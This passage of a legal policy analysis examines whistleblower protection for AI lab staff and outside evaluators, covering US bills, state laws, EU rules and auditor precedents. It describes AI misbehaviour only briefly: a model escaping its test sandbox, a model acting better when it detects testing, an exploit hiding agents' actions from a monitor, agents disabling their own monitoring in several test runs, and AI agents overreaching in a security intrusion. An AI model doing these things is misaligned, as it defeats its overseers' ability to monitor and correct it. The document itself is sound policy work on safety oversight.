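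The bill contains no fines. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to $10,000 per violation for an individual and up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue for an organisation ($50 million on revenue of $5 billion). They also propose prison for people who deliberately retaliate, for up to one year, or up to five if the objector had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Most AI safety objections would concern such a danger, so the longer sentence would be available in ordinary cases. Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions and rely on deterrence. But the threat could also deter managers from dismissing an underperforming employee who had objected.

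Another amendment would protect reports that a company had broken a state AI law. As drafted, the bill covers breaches of federal law but not state law, so someone who reported a breach of SB 53 would also have to show a danger to be protected. The amendments would also ban confidentiality agreements that discourage reports, even if the company never enforces them. The SEC already has such a rule for securities cases. It brought a record number of cases under that rule in fiscal 2024, including one that led to an $18 million penalty, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

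AIWI and CARMA published two papers in July 2026 that differ on whether to protect public disclosure, although Ganz and Koch helped write both. In the paper on the federal bill, they and their colleagues propose protecting it if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. Classified information would stay excluded. In their general guide, Ganz and Koch recommend against protecting public disclosure in American law because doing so would be unprecedented.

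That claim is too broad. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about planned cuts to security on flights. But the ruling concerns government employees, and Congress may be less willing to let private employees disclose a company's secrets to the press. The EU Directive already protects public disclosure in circumstances much like those in the first paper.

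### Progress in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill (S.1792) in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a matching House bill, H.R. 3460. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

On 4 June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan also released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft with its own whistleblower protections. It would also suspend state laws on AI model development for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules for frontier developers, had not yet had a hearing as of September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena,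 2026).

Trahan's office told Saxena that the package would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If that included SB 53's employee provisions, safety staff in California could lose protection unless Congress replaced it. General whistleblower statutes such as New York's section 740 would be more likely to survive, because they don't regulate how companies build models.

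In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The attempt failed, since Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November. It is unclear who blocked it.

The defence bill offers another route. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a version that the full House had passed with one from a Senate committee. On 4 December, negotiators expected to release the final text within days and had agreed to attach three measures on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland). On 5 December, it was still unclear whether the text would include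 the whistleblower amendment.

If it does not, and Congress does not pass Grassley's bill separately, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three Democratic senators co-sponsored the original bill, so someone in the new majority could reintroduce it.

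### A warning about a test environment

Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who warned the government before the Hugging Face attack that a model might get out of its test environment. Protection depends on where the employee works and exactly what she reports.

Suppose an engineer named Ines maintains the isolated servers where a frontier developer tests its models. She finds that a tool for downloading software leaves a path to the internet. She tells her manager that a model skilled at hacking could use that path to attack other companies. He adds an alarm but leaves the path open. Ines writes to the state attorney general, and seven weeks later the company fires her.

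In California, Ines could argue that she is a covered employee because keeping a model on its servers is part of managing the risk of losing control of it. She would then need reason to believe that a single escape could cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but stealing files from one company might cause far less harm. She has a better case if the developer's safety framework promises to isolate models during tests, because leaving the path open could violate the framework and therefore SB 53. Section 1102.5 would protect her for reporting this even if SB 53 doesn't cover her job. If the framework doesn't mention test environments, she may have no protection.

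New York has no billion-dollar threshold, but the danger must be to public health or safety. A model that could shut down hospitals or power stations would qualify more easily than one that could steal source code, so it matters which consequence Ines describes in her report. She told a supervisor first, as New York normally requires before an employee goes to a public body.

Under the Illinois Whistleblower Act, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that a similar danger exists. Ines could not yet rely on a developer's violation of its framework in Illinois. The duty to have a framework begins only in January 2028, a year after the employee protections take effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

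In the EU, Ines would cite the AI Act's requirement that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks. The company could reply that the Act mostly doesn't cover testing before a model goes on the market. This is a serious argument because one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. Still, Ines would need only reasonable grounds to think that the Act applied.

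The federal bill would suit her best, because it covers dangers to national security and sets no minimum amount of damage. The company would argue that the alarm was an appropriate response. However the company responded, the bill separately protects reports of security lapses that could let people acquire advanced AI "by theft or other means". Ines could therefore avoid the company's argument if she also had reason to believe an escaped model might copy its weights to an outside server, where someone could take them. The bill would cover her as the developer's employee or paid contractor, but probably not if she worked for an outside testing organisation.

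## What protects outside auditors and testers who object?

A developer cannot fire an outside assessor, but it can penalise them in other ways, often without giving a reason. Suppose a developer lets Anders, a tester, and his nonprofit evaluation group study an unreleased model for eight weeks without payment. In the sixth week, he finds signs that the model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. He writes that the developer's safety results may therefore be too favourable. The developer's researchers think he has misread the evidence.

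### Penalties that need no dismissal

The developer can let the eight weeks run out and invite a different group next time. That breaks no promise, because the first group had no right to a second invitation. But the threat is serious, because an evaluation group has much less to evaluate without access to the newest models. Experts quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

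The developer can also cut off access partway through a test. Testers who use ordinary customer accounts are the most exposed to this. In 2024 the film artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the image company Midjourney had apparently banned Southen's account after he reported that its model reproduced scenes from films. He opened two more accounts to finish the work and lost those too. His complaint was about copyright, but a ban would stop a safety test in the same way.

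Even if Anders keeps his access, the developer may control what he can publish. In July and August 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two groups could not independently disclose any redactions. They had agreed to these terms, so this was not a penalty. But such terms could let a developer remove an unwelcome finding without readers knowing.

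Finally, the developer can sue. The social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, after the group published critical research about hate speech on the site. X argued that the group had broken the site's terms of service by collecting posts automatically. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. AI companies' terms can also give them grounds to sue testers. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), now archived, forbade customers from trying to discover the underlying components of its systems. A tester might do this by getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions.

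The public evidence that developers have these powers is stronger than the evidence that they use them to punish evaluators. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have good reason not to complain, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that developers don't punish them. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for protection from company sanctions, among other things, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

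### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026).

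The new agreement is a clear improvement on METR's earlier terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Under the new agreement, if Anthropic removed the evidence for an important conclusion, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and that the removal was unjustified. Readers would not learn the evidence, but Anthropic would have to defend removing it.

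Only METR has these rights at Anthropic so far. Evaluators in the lowest of the company's three tiers need Anthropic's approval before they publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio's own rules bar developers from redacting its results to conceal unfavourable findings, but that does not help much if the developer can stop it from publishing at all.

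Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves approval for new evaluators while they learn how its models work and the two sides build a working relationship. A newcomer may well misunderstand a system or reveal something dangerous. But Anthropic also said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review, so SecureBio is judging a company that will soon decide whether to grant them.

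OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. thezvi quotes the main terms:

| Assessor | Scope and length | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers; six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date; a second assessment depends on further agreement | No specific terms quoted |
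| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

None of the terms described here limits either company's right to end an assessment early. OpenAI hardly needs that right, because the assessments are short. OpenAI and Transluce "share the intent" to carry out a second, roughly eight-week assessment with broader access in early 2027. If the first report is harsh, OpenAI could decide not to go ahead with the second without cancelling anything. Anthropic's standard contract for contractors, its *inbound services agreement*, provides for termination, but it is unclear whether the company uses it for evaluators.

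The agreements also affect employees who object. Mara might want to tell an embedded assessor about her March test before she risks going to a regulator. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee has told Apollo, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

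Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's power to approve individual members of some research teams. Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI says such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Developers legitimately fear that an evaluator will carry their secrets to a rival. One measure under discussion in October would have stopped people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. That would protect secrets but make evaluators more dependent on a single developer. METR's agreement with Anthropic relies instead on separation within METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even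 METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

### Why employee laws miss evaluators

Most whistleblower laws protect workers from their own employers, but Anders's employer is the evaluation group. If the developer ends the group's access, Anders still has his job and the developer hasn't dismissed anyone. If the group dismisses him to stay on good terms with the developer, his employer has punished him for reporting another company's conduct.

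Gitau and colleagues would close this gap in the federal whistleblower bill by replacing its "covered individual" with a "covered person". The new term would include anyone a developer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. A "person" could be an organisation, as under the False Claims Act, which lets private parties sue over fraud against the government. The ban on retaliation would apply to any entity with contractual influence over the person's work for the developer, whether or not the work is paid. Anders could therefore bring a claim against the developer or his own employer, and the group could bring one too. They could choose to go directly to federal court instead of using the Labor Department's procedure.

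Congress has extended whistleblower laws to contractors and subsidiaries before. Since 2013, it has protected employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing. It also amended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to cover subsidiaries, after the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that the Act also protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

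These precedents support Anders's claim against his employer better than the group's claim against the developer. The workers in *Lawson* sued the private firms that employed them. European law fits the group's claim more closely. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also protects organisations that a reporting person works for, and its examples of retaliation include the early termination of a contract for goods or services. A developer could still argue that an expired invitation is not an early termination.

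The proposal would also need different remedies. The federal bill offers reinstatement and double back pay, but double back pay would give nothing to a group in an unpaid partnership. A judge could order the developer to restore the group's access, but by then the developer might have released the model or replaced it. Fixed damages, or an order allowing the group to publish its finding, would probably be more useful.

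The condition of access under a written agreement is also broad. It would cover a bank that a developer had allowed to try an unreleased model, and the bank might describe a price dispute as a safety objection. The bill's requirement of a reasonable belief would exclude some such claims. But the proposal would not cover someone who tests a public model through an ordinary account, even if he finds the same fault as Anders.

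### The FRONTIER Act as a dispute process

A law can also protect assessors by letting them object through a channel the developer does not control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July as H.R. 9925, would do this through "independent verification organisations" licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer would have to retain one if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The assessor would judge whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It could therefore object to a model that violates no law or company promise.

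The bill sets a timetable for each objection:

| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report, when an earlier conclusion no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor reports to the department and the developer at the same time | At least every six months | Within 7 days of reaching the new conclusion |
| Developer tells the assessor what it will do | Within 14 days | Within 7 days |
| Assessor gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that is enough | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
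| Developer sends the opinion to the department | Within 30 days of the report | Within 21 days of the report |
| Developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy | Within 30 days of the report | No duty to publish |

The first step protects the assessor best. If the department and the developer receive the report at the same time, the developer cannot suppress the objection by ending the contract after reading it. The assessor's later opinion goes through the developer, but a developer that omits something material could be fined up to $1 million for each day the violation continues.

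The public would see less. A developer could redact trade secrets, security details and its methods of preventing risks, though it would have to describe and justify each redaction. The Commerce Department, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask for a review of an excessive redaction. The assessor could not request a review, but it could report the redaction to an attorney general as a violation. The bill also doesn't require a developer to publish supplemental reports. If an assessor approved a model in January and withdrew its approval in March, the public might see only the approval until the next regular report.

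Mara's dispute would fit the supplemental procedure. An assessor that had relied on the March test might decide that six more weeks of training made its approval invalid. Even if it reported this immediately, the developer's reply and the assessor's opinion could take 14 days. The release was nine days away, and the timetable does not require the developer to delay it.

A faster procedure applies to emergencies. If an assessor determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the assessor need not be sure that anyone will be harmed. But the assessor must decide that the safeguards are inadequate, and Mara might not be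 ready to do that with a 40 percent suspicion about one test.

### What the assessor stands to lose

The bill would give licensed assessors immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by models they assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and the victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity would make it easier to find assessors, since few nonprofits could survive a lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster. But it would protect an assessor that approved the model as much as one that objected. It also would not cover a developer's lawsuit accusing an assessor of revealing trade secrets, which an objecting assessor has more reason to fear.

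The threat of losing a licence, by contrast, gives assessors a reason to report faults. The department would have to revoke an assessor's licence if a model the assessor had verified fell short of the required level of safety. The assessor could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer had failed to make them. A vague warning would not be enough. However, the bill makes no exception for an assessor that worked carefully and missed a fault that no reasonable expert would have found. An assessor could therefore lose its licence over something discovered only later, whereas a reasonable-grounds test would judge Mara on what she knew at the time.

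That gives the assessor a strong reason to report any serious doubt. The developer's freedom to choose another assessor gives it a reason not to. An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how these pressures compare. Let p be the chance that an unreported fault comes to light and costs the assessor its licence, and V the value of all its contracts. Let s be the chance that the developer drops the assessor for reporting the fault, and C the value of that developer's contract. If the assessor cares only about money, it reports when

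pV > sC

If s is 0.5, an assessor with five equally valuable clients (V = 5C) reports whenever p is above 0.1, while an assessor with only one client (V = C) reports only when p is above 0.5. The threat of revocation is therefore least effective for the assessors that depend most on one developer. Such dependence could be common, because few companies are large enough to need a licensed assessor under the bill.

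As introduced, the bill's rules on assessments would not forbid a developer to replace an assessor openly because it objected. The bill does offer some indirect protection. The new assessor would also need a licence, and the department would still have the old report and could order another assessment to check the findings.

According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November 2026 that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would require more incident reports, add audits of AI systems that help build new models, and override only those state AI laws that are less strict. None of the reported changes would protect an assessor from being replaced.

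The FRONTIER Act would also require a narrower annual audit for a larger group of developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer could not make payment depend on the result, but it could hire a different auditor the following year. Illinois's new AI law also requires audits, but its ban on retaliation covers only a developer's own safety staff, so an auditor that lost its next contract after an unfavourable report could not use it. The Illinois duty to have a framework begins only in January 2028, so nobody yet knows how developers there will treat critical auditors.

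### Rules that protect financial auditors

Financial auditors have the same basic problem, because the companies they examine pay them. Lawmakers have dealt with it in several ways, some of which would work for AI.

A listed company in the United States that replaces its auditor must announce the change within four business days. It must disclose any serious disagreement with the auditor over roughly the last two years, including any they later resolved. The former auditor writes a letter stating whether it accepts the company's account, and the company files the letter publicly.

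This rule would transfer easily because nobody has to decide who was right. If the developer replaced Anders's group, it would have to disclose that the group doubted its safety results, and the group could correct a misleading description. Lawmakers would have to extend the rule to short assessments that end without renewal, since OpenAI's agreements run for weeks or months. They would also have to provide for confidential disclosure to the government, in case even a general description of the dispute revealed a dangerous capability.

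American law also protects some reports that auditors make to the government. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds a significant illegal act that management has failed to correct must tell the board. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it does not, the auditor must send its report to the SEC, and nobody can bring a private lawsuit over what that report says. Auditors have rarely used the procedure. The GAO counted about 30 such reports from 1996 to 2003.

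The FRONTIER Act improves on the first part of section 10A by sending every assessment directly to the government, but it lacks the second part, immunity for the contents of the report. Congress could add that immunity in one sentence and limit it to statements the assessor did not know to be false. The bill already forbids assessors from "knowingly" making material misrepresentations, so the two rules would be consistent.

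European law goes further by restricting dismissal itself. Under the EU's 2006 audit directive, a company needs proper grounds to dismiss its statutory auditor, and a difference of opinion about accounting treatments or audit procedures doesn't qualify. A similar rule would protect Anders's group most directly, but it would also be the hardest to apply. Accounting has detailed standards that help distinguish a bad auditor from one who merely disagrees with the company. The developer complains that Anders misread the evidence, which could be a difference of opinion or a sign of incompetence. Someone would have to decide which it was, or the developer might have to keep an incompetent assessor.

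A compromise would require the Commerce Department's consent before a developer replaces an assessor that has an unresolved objection. The department could ask whether the assessor had followed the methods in its licensing plan, which the department would already have approved. It would not have to decide whether the objection was correct. A developer could still remove an incompetent assessor, but it would need evidence from the assessor's work, not just a complaint about its conclusion.

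Even under good rules, an assessor may not object. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while the American rules on disclosure and section 10A reports were in force. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later restricted such consulting and gave independent directors the power to hire and dismiss a listed company's auditor. An AI developer could similarly let independent directors choose its assessors now.

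### Testers without an invitation

People outside AI companies find many faults by trying to make public models misbehave. These testers have no contract or licence, and they may have to break the terms of service to do the work. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues propose that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would not sue over good-faith research that follows established rules for disclosing faults. A technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account from suspension.

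A tester needs protection from both lawsuits and account suspensions. A promise not to sue would not have helped Southen, who lost his accounts without any lawsuit. But a developer cannot exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, because a criminal seeking help with a weapon may type the same requests as a tester. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, or that developers could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Vetting would be quicker when a test begins, but an appeal would also help people without a university's backing.

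Computer security offers a partial model for protecting outside testers. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, which means testing for a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm and using the results mainly to make people safer. The policy does not stop a company from suing. It may not cover some AI tests, since an AI system that gives dangerous advice does not necessarily have a security flaw.

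Good faith requires more of an uninvited tester than of an employee. An employee like Mara has to believe what she reports, but she already had permission to see the test logs. An uninvited tester can be honest and correct about a fault and still have caused needless harm in finding it. Safe harbour protection therefore has to depend on the tester's methods as well as his beliefs.

A dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral, a security startup, shows how hard it can be to protect outside testers. eSecurity Planet reported in October 2026 that Cathedral's researchers said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had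 overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which sets out how outsiders may look for security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

Cathedral was right that its agents could get in. Whether it deserved protection depends on what the bug-bounty rules allowed and whether the agents went further than they needed to. Opening one harmless file might have proved the flaw as well as reaching salary records did. Anthropic can give permission to test its own systems, but not necessarily a supplier's third-party software. The "covered person" proposal would probably not help Cathedral unless a written agreement had given it access to a non-public AI system or related safety information.

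Under a reasonable-grounds test, a judge could ask whether a competent security researcher who read the same rules would have thought they permitted the intrusion. To answer that, the judge would need the agents' logs and enough expertise to tell a necessary step from an excessive one. The judge would also have to decide how far Cathedral's researchers were responsible for steps their agents chose.

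## Can reasonable grounds be judged when the facts are technical?

A judge who has never trained a model may have to decide whether a tester's worry about one was reasonable. In July 2026 Ganz and Koch proposed that the law protect an objector if a reasonable person in the same position, with "a similar level of expertise", would share her belief. A judge would therefore compare Mara with other people who test models for weapons risks, rather than with the general public.

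The proposal concerns only the objective half of the usual two-part test. The judge must also find that Mara honestly believed her warning. Courts have applied similar standards to nurses, accountants, doctors and pilots for years. The rulings show that expertise can help an objector or count against her.

### When expertise helps and when it hurts

The objectors in the Administrative Review Board's *Sylvester v. Parexel International LLC* (2011) knew how drug trials should run. Theresa Neuschafer, a research nurse, noticed that four participants' charts lacked the times of some cognitive tests. She alleged that a colleague filled the gaps with the current time, and that the study's coordinator called this "no big deal". Kathy Sylvester, who managed the trial records, later reported that blood samples had been given false times too. A layperson might have agreed with the coordinator, but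 Sylvester's training let her explain that a wrong sample time corrupts the analysis of the drug, which made the complaint more credible. The board assumed the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether anyone had falsified data.

Expertise counted against Laura Waldon, a licensed accountant at the funeral company Stewart Enterprises. She suspected that the company was overstating its profit by ignoring official guidance on when to record sales. Her evidence came from internal accounts, which she knew did not have to follow that guidance. In *Allen v. Administrative Review Board* (2008), the Fifth Circuit assessed her belief "from the perspective of an accounting expert". She lost, partly because she could have checked the company's published accounts. The court did not decide whether the law would have protected a layperson who made the same complaint.

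A court may need to hear evidence before deciding how much someone's expertise should count against them. Kevin Wallace, a vice-president at the oil refiner Tesoro, said the company was counting taxes as revenue. A trial judge dismissed his case before hearing evidence, but the Fifth Circuit revived part of it in 2015. 600 Camp's *The building blocks of pleading SOX* (2015) quotes the appeal judges' view that how much weight to give his accounting expertise was a factual dispute. In 2019, with evidence before it, the same court ruled against him. He had reviewed and helped certify the company's annual report, which disclosed how the company treated those taxes.

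British tribunals treat doctors in much the same way. In *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board* (2011), the Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected the appeal of a hospital doctor who had made allegations about colleagues' treatment of patients. It gave the example of a healthy young man who dies during a routine operation. An onlooker might reasonably suspect a mistake, but a surgeon, whose suspicion deserves more respect, should look at the records before voicing it.

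Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *UK HR Two-Minute Monthly* (2024) describes a later case in which a London paediatrician complained that her hospital had an above-average rate of necrotising enterocolitis, a serious illness in newborn babies, and that there had been "a few deaths". An audit she had carried out with junior doctors put the rate no higher than the national average, and there had been one death. The tribunal found her belief unreasonable, though it accepted her separate complaint about a colleague's poor handover of patients. She still lost, because the handover complaint had not influenced the managers who suspended and disciplined her. The tribunal could compare her claims with her own figures without knowing how to treat the illness. A judge could compare a tester's message with her test log in the same way.

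An employer's official approval of an action does not make an objection to it unreasonable. The U.S. Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Reporter* describes the case of an airline employee who refused to fly an aircraft with a faulty door mechanism. The airline had formally postponed the repair under a procedure that lets aircraft fly with certain parts out of order, and it tried to persuade the employee that the flight was safe. The Administrative Review Board still upheld a finding that the employee's belief was reasonable. By analogy, Mara's belief could remain reasonable after the head of evaluations explained his reasons and signed the release.

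Agreement from colleagues helps less than an objector might expect. Nguyen describes the Jazz Aviation arbitration, in which one pilot gave a statement repeating the dismissed captain's concerns about alleged bribery. The arbitrator still found that the captain had not acted reasonably, because he had no evidence. A pilot's training gives no special insight into bribery, so the case is a weak guide to disputes about safety tests, but American courts have taken the same view of professional disagreements. A hundred signatures from other testers would be some evidence that competent people share Mara's belief, but she would still have to show what the belief was based on.

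### "Would" or "could"

Ganz and Koch ask what a reasonable expert "would" believe, and that word could defeat the purpose of their standard. Mara and the head of evaluations are both competent, but they disagree. If a reasonable tester can hold only one opinion, the judge has to decide the technical question to choose between them. If the law asks what a reasonable tester *could* believe, the judge only has to find that a competent person might hold Mara's opinion.

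American courts use both "would" and "could" when they test whether a belief was reasonable. Justia's *Beacom v. Oracle America, Inc* (2016) summarises the Eighth Circuit's version as what a reasonable person with the same training and experience "would believe". For federal government employees, the question in the Federal Circuit's *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004) was whether a "disinterested observer" who knew the essential facts "could" reasonably conclude that the agency had done wrong. The same court wrote "would" in *Etzel v. EPA* (2024). The judges may have meant the same thing each time, but a legislature writing a new AI law could avoid the ambiguity by choosing "could".

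When experts are divided, an objector can face years of dispute, as John White did. White ran education programmes for Air Force staff at a base in Nevada. In 1992 he criticised new quality standards for the colleges that taught there, calling them academically unsound and too burdensome. The Air Force moved him to a job outside education. He argued that federal law protected his criticism as a disclosure of "gross mismanagement", and the dispute lasted more than a decade.

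White knew of complaints from thirteen colleges, but at least fifty took part in the programme. His own lawyer conceded that reasonable people could disagree about the standards. The court ruled that a lawful policy is gross mismanagement only if the agency's error is "not debatable among reasonable people". White lost because the other side also had a reasonable case. Under that rule, Mara would lose if the company showed that the head of evaluations was competent and had considered the matter.

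The "debatable" rule does not apply to every kind of objection. The judges in *White* exempted reports of lawbreaking. Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told the Washington Post in 2003 that her force was too small to protect the public, and the government dismissed her. An employment board called this a policy disagreement and refused to protect her. The Federal Circuit held in 2008 that the board had applied the wrong test, because Chambers was reporting a danger to public safety. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the court ruled that the law protected one of her statements, which said that accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four.

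SB 53, the new Illinois law and the federal AI bill all protect reports of dangers and breaches, so courts should not apply that rule to them. A developer's lawyers will probably still try to describe a disputed release as a policy choice. OpenAI's complaints procedure already lets reviewers close a safety concern as "a business or policy decision".

### Three failures in forty runs

Suppose a developer's safety framework forbids releasing any AI agent that disables its own monitoring more than 5 percent of the time. Hanna, a tester, runs the final version 40 times, and it disables its monitoring in three of those runs. She reports to the state attorney general that the model probably exceeds the limit. Her team leader thinks the three failures were bad luck.

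The observed rate is 3/40, or 7.5 percent. But another 40 runs might produce one failure or six, so the model's true rate could be quite different. A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with the result. Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.075 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 2.6 to 19.9 percent. The limit of 5 percent lies inside it, so the data settle neither side's claim. A model whose true rate was exactly 5 percent would fail three or more times in 40 runs about a third of the time.

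A perfect score would not have settled the matter either. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of no failures in 40 runs is (1 − r)⁴⁰, which falls to 5 percent only when r reaches about 7.2 percent, so lower rates would remain plausible. To rule out a rate of 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, the company would need 59 runs without a failure. If the model kept failing at 7.5 percent, it would take about 300 runs for the whole Wilson interval to lie above the limit.

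Managers may never see such a range. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that only about 16 percent used statistical methods to compare results.

Hanna and her team leader could agree on all the arithmetic and still disagree about the model. If she treats every possible failure rate as equally likely before the test, three failures in 40 runs give an 85 percent chance that the true rate is above 5 percent. If her team leader also counts 60 clean runs on the version that existed before the last two weeks of training, he has three failures in 100 runs, and the same calculation gives a 25 percent chance. Like Mara and the head of evaluations, they disagree about whether the older version is similar enough to count.

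A tribunal can find Hanna's objection reasonable without estimating the true rate or deciding whether the company should have released the model. It would first establish exactly what she claimed, then what she knew or could easily have found out. An expert witness could tell the tribunal whether a competent tester might leave out the older runs. If so, her belief was reasonable, even if her team leader's was too.

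The result depends on what Hanna writes:

| Hanna's claim | Could a competent tester believe it? |
|---|---|
| The test does not show that the model meets the limit | Yes, and this would be true even after 0 failures in 40 |
| The model probably exceeds the limit | Yes, if she has a reason to leave out the older runs |
| The model fails one run in five | No, because she has picked the top of the interval and ignored the rest |
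| The model failed three times, although the logs show that two "failures" were server crashes | No, because she could have read the logs |

Whether there was a breach also depends on the framework's wording. If its limit applied to the observed rate in the final test, 7.5 percent would be a breach and nobody would need an interval. The company might then dispute what counts as a failure. If the agent switched its monitoring back on within a second in one of the three runs, and the company excluded that run, the failure rate would be 2 in 40, exactly at the limit.

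### Experts who disagree about catastrophe

Hanna's dispute is about a rate that more runs could measure, but repeated runs can't measure the risk of a catastrophe. In the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote that some experts considered it implausible that people would lose control of AI, others thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

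The disagreement also affects whom a judge should count as an expert. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Broadly, one group saw AI as a controllable tool and the other saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Only 21 percent of those surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as money or computing power. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

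Suppose a safety researcher objects that a new model has a 10 percent chance of escaping human control. The developer could call a distinguished engineer who considers the figure absurd, and the researcher could call an equally distinguished one who thinks it is too low. The judge may hear mostly from people who have never studied the question if "similar expertise" means expertise in AI generally, or from people who chose their field because they were already worried if it means expertise in catastrophic risk. The choice of definition could decide the case before anyone examines the model.

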